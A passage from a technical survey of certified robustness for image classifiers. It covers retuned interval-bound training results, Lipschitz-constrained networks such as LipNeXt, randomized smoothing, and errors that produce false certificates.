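| MNIST, 0.3 | Interval bounds, retuned | 98.52% | 94.00% |
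| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval bounds, retuned | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR, retuned | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Interval bounds, retuned | 50.98% | 35.35% |

On MNIST, AD-CERT reaches a standard accuracy of 99.25% at radius 0.1 and 98.85% at 0.3, so robust training lowers accuracy by at most 0.75 and 1.15 points. MNIST probably suits interval bounds because its pixels are nearly black or white, which lets a function like the nested ramp remove the perturbation.

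On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy drops substantially at both radii. Hwang and colleagues put the best ordinary networks at over 99%, at least 17 points above the retuned SABR at 2/255 and 43 points above it at 8/255. Certified training accounts for only part of this gap, because the record ordinary networks have different designs. At 2/255, the adversarially trained seven-layer network is about 10 points below them, and certified training accounts for another 7 to 9. At 8/255, a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant certifies 40.39% of images, more than any of these methods.

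### How tuning distorts comparisons

Every method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the weight of the interval loss. Most papers report one choice of settings, so a method can look better just because its authors aimed for a different balance. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results that no other settings improve on in both measures at once. They trained 300 networks per method on each benchmark.

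Retuning changed the ranking of the two leading methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. An earlier benchmark, tuned for certified accuracy, gave MTL-IBP 78.82% standard and 64.41% certified accuracy, and SABR 77.86% and 63.61%, so MTL-IBP seemed better on both measures. After retuning, SABR had the highest standard accuracy (81.96%, with 64.11% certified), and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy (64.54%, with 79.87% standard).

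Older methods improved even more. CROWN-IBP, which combines CROWN with interval bounds, rose from 67.60% standard and 57.11% certified accuracy to 76.33% and 60.94%. Much of its apparent disadvantage had come from poor tuning. At a radius of 8/255, all the methods gave similar results, and plain interval training was among the best for some trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

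Small differences between methods may also be due to chance. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences as insignificant. AD-CERT beat the best earlier ReLU network in certified accuracy by 0.48 points at 2/255 and 0.32 at 8/255.

The retuned figures also overstate how well the networks would do on new images. To match common practice, Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on the test images. When they instead chose the settings on a held-out fifth of the training images, every method had a worse Pareto front on the test images at 2/255, and nearly all results were worse at 8/255.

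## Non-linear networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

If a network's scores cannot change faster than a known rate, a single division can prove that a prediction is robust, as it can for a linear classifier. Without this bound, a verifier may need minutes per prediction. Networks designed this way can have decision boundaries of any shape, so in principle the design does not reduce accuracy. In practice, they still lose a lot of accuracy on large photo datasets, and until recently they did on CIFAR-10 too.

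### From a gap in scores to a radius

The Lipschitz constant of a score F is the smallest number L for which

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖

for every x and δ. With two classes, the score cannot change sign until the perturbation reaches size |F(x)|/L, so that is a valid certificate. For a linear score, L is the dual norm of the weights and the certificate is exact. For other scores it is a lower bound, because F may change more slowly than L on the way to the boundary.

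With more classes, the network outputs a list of scores, and L limits how far the whole list can move in ℓ2 distance. If the list moves by s, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most √2 × s, which happens when one falls by s/√2 and the other rises by s/√2. Therefore

certified ℓ2 radius = (top score − second score) / (√2 L)

A gap of 1.7 with L = 2 gives a radius of 0.6. Without L, the gap is uninformative. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, but moving the image by about 0.07 removed the gap. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same photograph.

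### Building a network with a known constant

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so designers bound it by multiplying the constants of its layers. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For a linear layer under ℓ2 attack, the constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1.

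The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is over a million, and every certificate is over a million times too small.

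Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Some methods add a penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, but this makes them only approximately orthogonal. Others use a formula that turns any matrix into an orthogonal one, or an optimiser that keeps the weights orthogonal at every step. Attention, the layer in transformers that multiplies parts of the input by one another, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

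The activation function also matters. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each of its two layers has a spectral norm of √2, so the product of the norms bounds the Lipschitz constant at 2, although the true constant of |x| is 1. A residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input, gives a tighter bound here. The layer x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|, and its bound is 1.

### The bound alone excludes no boundary

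For any decision boundary, we can define the score as the signed distance to it, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score gives every input the same label as the original classifier. Moving an input by δ changes its distance to the boundary by at most ‖δ‖. If the input crosses the boundary, ‖δ‖ is at least the sum of its distances before and after the move, so the score still changes by at most ‖δ‖. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, and the certificate equals the true distance. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) proves a corresponding result that, for any Lipschitz classifier, some score with the same labels has exact certificates.

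The certificate depends heavily on the score, as the rounding network for Nakkiran's majority task shows. A typical positive input has 5,100 entries of 1 and 4,900 of −1, so the network gives it a score of 200. But if all the entries were near zero, each of the network's 10,000 ramps would have slope 2, and an ℓ∞ perturbation could change the score by 20,000 times its size. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 20,000, and the certificate for the typical input is 200/20,000 = 0.01.

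The true radius is about 0.52. If an attacker lowers every entry by ε, with ε between 0.5 and 1.5, the ramps at −1 stay there and the other 5,100 fall to 2(1 − ε). The score reaches zero when 5,100 × 2(1 − ε) = 4,900, which gives ε ≈ 0.52. The network's robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is 97.7%, but its Lipschitz constant can certify an input at that radius only if all 10,000 entries agree.

The decision boundary is good enough here, but the score is a poor measure of an input's distance from it. The steep part of each ramp determines the Lipschitz constant, although no unaltered entry is near that part. Interval bounds can avoid this problem because they consider only how the network behaves inside the perturbation ball.

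The median of the entries is a better score for the same task. If no entry moves by more than ε, neither does the median, so its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 1. The median of the typical input is 1, which gives a certificate of 1. The median's sign agrees with the majority on every unaltered input, so standard, robust and certified accuracy are all 97.7% at a radius of 0.5.

### Which networks can approximate every such score

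Computing a median requires sorting, which the GroupSort activation function does by splitting a layer's values into groups and sorting each group. Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks with bounded weights can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof is for ℓ∞ distance and doesn't transfer immediately to ℓ2.

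Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove the ℓ2 result for residual networks with ReLU. Their layers have the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖²

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. With suitable weights, one such layer turns a pair (f, g) into (max(f, g), min(f, g)), which is what GroupSort does with a group of two. The proof uses a general theorem about families of 1-Lipschitz functions. Such a family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set if it meets two conditions. It must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, and for any two inputs it must contain a function that takes any two chosen values there, provided the values differ by no more than the distance between the inputs.

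In the first version of the result, the network can be as wide and deep as necessary, but its first matrix has no explicit limit, which makes the constraint hard to enforce in training. The second version adds linear layers with bounded norms between the residual ones. It needs only a fixed width, and every layer satisfies a simple constraint.

The case of several outputs is less clear. Murari and colleagues write that their result extends to it, but a year later Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown. The single-output theorems are still enough to show that a sufficiently large network can be both accurate and certifiable on classes at least 2r apart. The classifier in the proof by Yang and colleagues uses only the distance to each class, and a separate single-output network can approximate each distance. For an unaltered input, the two smallest distances differ by at least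 about 2r. Moving the input shrinks that difference by at most twice the distance moved, so the certificate is about r.

### Corners and extra capacity

GroupSort and ReLU networks are piecewise linear, meaning their scores are made up of flat pieces. Leino proves that this prevents exact ℓ2 certificates for some boundaries, even when the Lipschitz constant is known exactly.

The problem occurs at corners. Suppose an input of two numbers belongs to the negative class if both are below zero, and let the score be the larger of the two. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and is zero exactly on the class boundary. At (0.8, 0.8) it gives a certificate of 0.8, but the nearest point of the boundary is the corner at (0, 0), which is 1.13 away. The certificate is too small because the points with a score of 1 form another right angle instead of following the arc of points at distance 1 from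 the corner.

The gap grows with dimension. With d numbers instead of two, the input (0.8, …, 0.8) is 0.8√d from the corner but still has a certificate of 0.8. Leino considers the cube of side ε just outside the corner, where this score cannot certify any point at radius ε. The share of the cube that is actually within ε of the boundary falls from 79% in two dimensions to 0.25% in ten, so in ten dimensions nearly all the points in the cube are robust at radius ε but cannot be certified at that radius.

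A larger network can round off its score around the corner with many small flat pieces. Leino tested this on artificial two-dimensional data placed exactly ε from such a corner. Two hidden units are enough to represent the best boundary, but the trained network needed 200 to certify almost all the data. With 2 or 20 units, training made the corner of the boundary less sharp. A network too small to certify the best boundary can therefore also lose standard accuracy, because training bends the boundary into a shape that is easier to certify.

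Leino warns against extrapolating the factor of 100 from a toy example. Extra units may also help less on new inputs, because rounding a corner lowers the training loss only if the corner is near a training example. Leino proposes a smooth activation function that still preserves distances, which would allow a curved score without extra units.

### How the loss trades accuracy for radius

If a 1-Lipschitz network can draw any boundary, the loss decides which one training prefers. Suppose there are ten training inputs and two possible boundaries, and the score is the signed distance. Boundary A classifies nine inputs correctly at a distance of 0.5 and misclassifies the tenth by 0.1. Boundary B classifies all ten correctly at a distance of 0.1. The total logistic loss depends on how much one scales up the scores:

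| | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.4 | Loss, scores × 1 | Loss, scores × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary A | 90% | 90% | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Boundary B | 100% | 0% | 6.4 | 0.4 |

When scores are small, the logistic loss is almost linear, so training increases the average distance even if this leaves some inputs misclassified. The loss on correctly classified inputs is close to zero when scores are large, so misclassified inputs account for most of the loss.

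Training methods control this with a temperature, a number by which they divide the scores inside the loss. Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing by a temperature of 1/32 is equivalent to allowing a Lipschitz constant of 32. Rescaling a network after training does not change its certificates, because the gap and the constant change by the same factor, but rescaling during training changes which network results. Chiron and colleagues cite *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) for the finding that increasing the constant shifts the balance from robustness towards accuracy.

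The loss can also subtract an offset from the correct class's score. It then becomes small only when the network scores the correct class above every other class by more than the offset. The offset is typically √2Lε, because a gap of that size certifies the input at radius ε.

Chiron and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different constants and no offset, and compared them with networks that had no Lipschitz constraint:

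| Training | Standard accuracy | Under ℓ2 attack, 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | none |
| Adversarial | 87.0% | 61.9% | none |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

Multiplying every score by 128 turns a network with L = 1 into one with L = 128 without changing its predicted labels. All five constrained networks could therefore represent the same decision boundaries, so the 25-point range in standard accuracy comes from training. The network with L = 1 did worse than the one with L = 4 on all three measures, so setting L that low reduced accuracy without any benefit. At L = 128, the certificates are nearly useless, even though a third of the images withstood an attack at a much larger radius.

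None of these networks was as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained network. The network with L = 32 had about the same standard accuracy, but its accuracy under attack was 20 points lower, although the attack may overestimate the adversarially trained network's robustness.

Chiron and colleagues propose choosing L automatically. After each pass through the training data, they test the network on held-out images, then lower L if the network is overconfident and raise it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10, with a standard accuracy of about 87%. At this value, the network's confidence matches how often it is right, but its certified accuracy is only 34.5% in one experiment and 25.8% in another. Adding an offset of 3 raised certified accuracy to 63.1% and lowered standard accuracy to 76.9%.

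### LipNeXt and the effect of size

Most certified networks of this kind have had at most about 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built much larger ones from steps that take little computation. A LipNeXt layer multiplies the values at each pixel by orthogonal matrices, shifts some of the values to a neighbouring pixel, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the values. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs. The shifts replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels with trained weights. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

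The optimiser keeps each matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a small rotation at every step instead of adding a correction. It approximates the rotation with a few terms of a series and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

The table gives the results under ℓ2 attack. "Generated" means that training also used artificial images from a diffusion model.

| Data | Parameters | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
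|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

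When trained without generated images, the larger CIFAR-10 network had higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues report that scaling up further kept raising standard accuracy and lowering certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on a small training set. With generated images, the larger network was better on every measure, so the amount of data, not the size of the network, had limited certified accuracy.

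The largest network's standard accuracy of 92.7% is close to the 93.0% of the ordinary network in the experiments by Chiron and colleagues, but the latter was much smaller and used no generated images. The best ordinary networks exceed 99%, which is more than 6 points above 92.7%.

These figures also allow a rough comparison with interval training. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most √3072 × 2/255, or about 111/255, so an ℓ2 certificate of that size covers the whole ℓ∞ ball. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at 108/255 and should certify slightly fewer at 111/255. Retuned interval training certified 55.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but its standard accuracy was only 71.4%. The mixed methods certified about 65% and had a standard accuracy of around 80%. LipNeXt is much more accurate on unaltered images, but part of its advantage comes from the generated images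 and its greater size.

The losses are much larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii, without generated images:

| Parameters | Radius | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

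Ordinary networks have exceeded 75% accuracy on ImageNet since about 2016. The two networks with 2 billion parameters have the same design and training images, so the 16-point difference in their standard accuracy comes from aiming for a larger radius.

In tests on 400 of the classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised standard accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The evidence that size helps is weaker at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues claim a 3-point gain in certified accuracy over earlier work, but their results include an earlier network with a certified accuracy of 40.7%, which had 86 million parameters and was trained with generated images. The 2-billion-parameter network's certified accuracy is only 0.5 points higher, though its standard accuracy is 4.7 points higher.

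### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound without restricting the network. Suppose it takes its vote over copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and let p be the probability that the network chooses the winning class on a noisy copy. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the network. With two classes, the prediction changes when p reaches ½, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, so

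certified radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the radius is 0.82. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary.

The noise can reduce accuracy by erasing small regions. The classifier from the four-point example labels the interval from 5 to 15 as + and everything else as −. At the input 10, noise with σ = 2 leaves 98.8% of copies inside the interval, and the certificate is 4.5. With σ = 5, only 68% stay inside, and the certificate drops to 2.4. With σ = 10, most copies fall outside, and the smoothed classifier labels every input −.

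Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so smoothing estimates it from samples, and the certificate may be wrong. According to Hu and colleagues, existing methods usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, which takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image. Most experiments therefore use 1,000 test images or fewer. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ.

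In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) found that their Lipschitz network ran about 600 times faster than smoothing when labelling every pixel in a street scene, with comparable certificates. On accuracy, Leino judged in 2023 that smoothing clearly certified more images than methods with deterministic guarantees. Hu and colleagues chose the radius of 1 on ImageNet because it is common in work on smoothing, but they compared LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks.

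### False certificates

Errors in the program that computes certificates can make those certificates wrong. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who wrote a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness and found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known method for training Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, this code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified.

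Power iteration, the standard way to compute a spectral norm, is one source of error. It multiplies a vector by the matrix repeatedly and approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. If 20 layers each have a norm of 1 and power iteration gives 0.98 for each, the estimated product is 0.67 and every certificate is 50% too large. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the norm from above, so stopping early only makes the certificates smaller than necessary.

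Rounding is another source of error. LipNeXt is trained with low-precision numbers to save time, and Brau and colleagues caution that its Lipschitz bound therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training, not just in the final calculation of the certificate.
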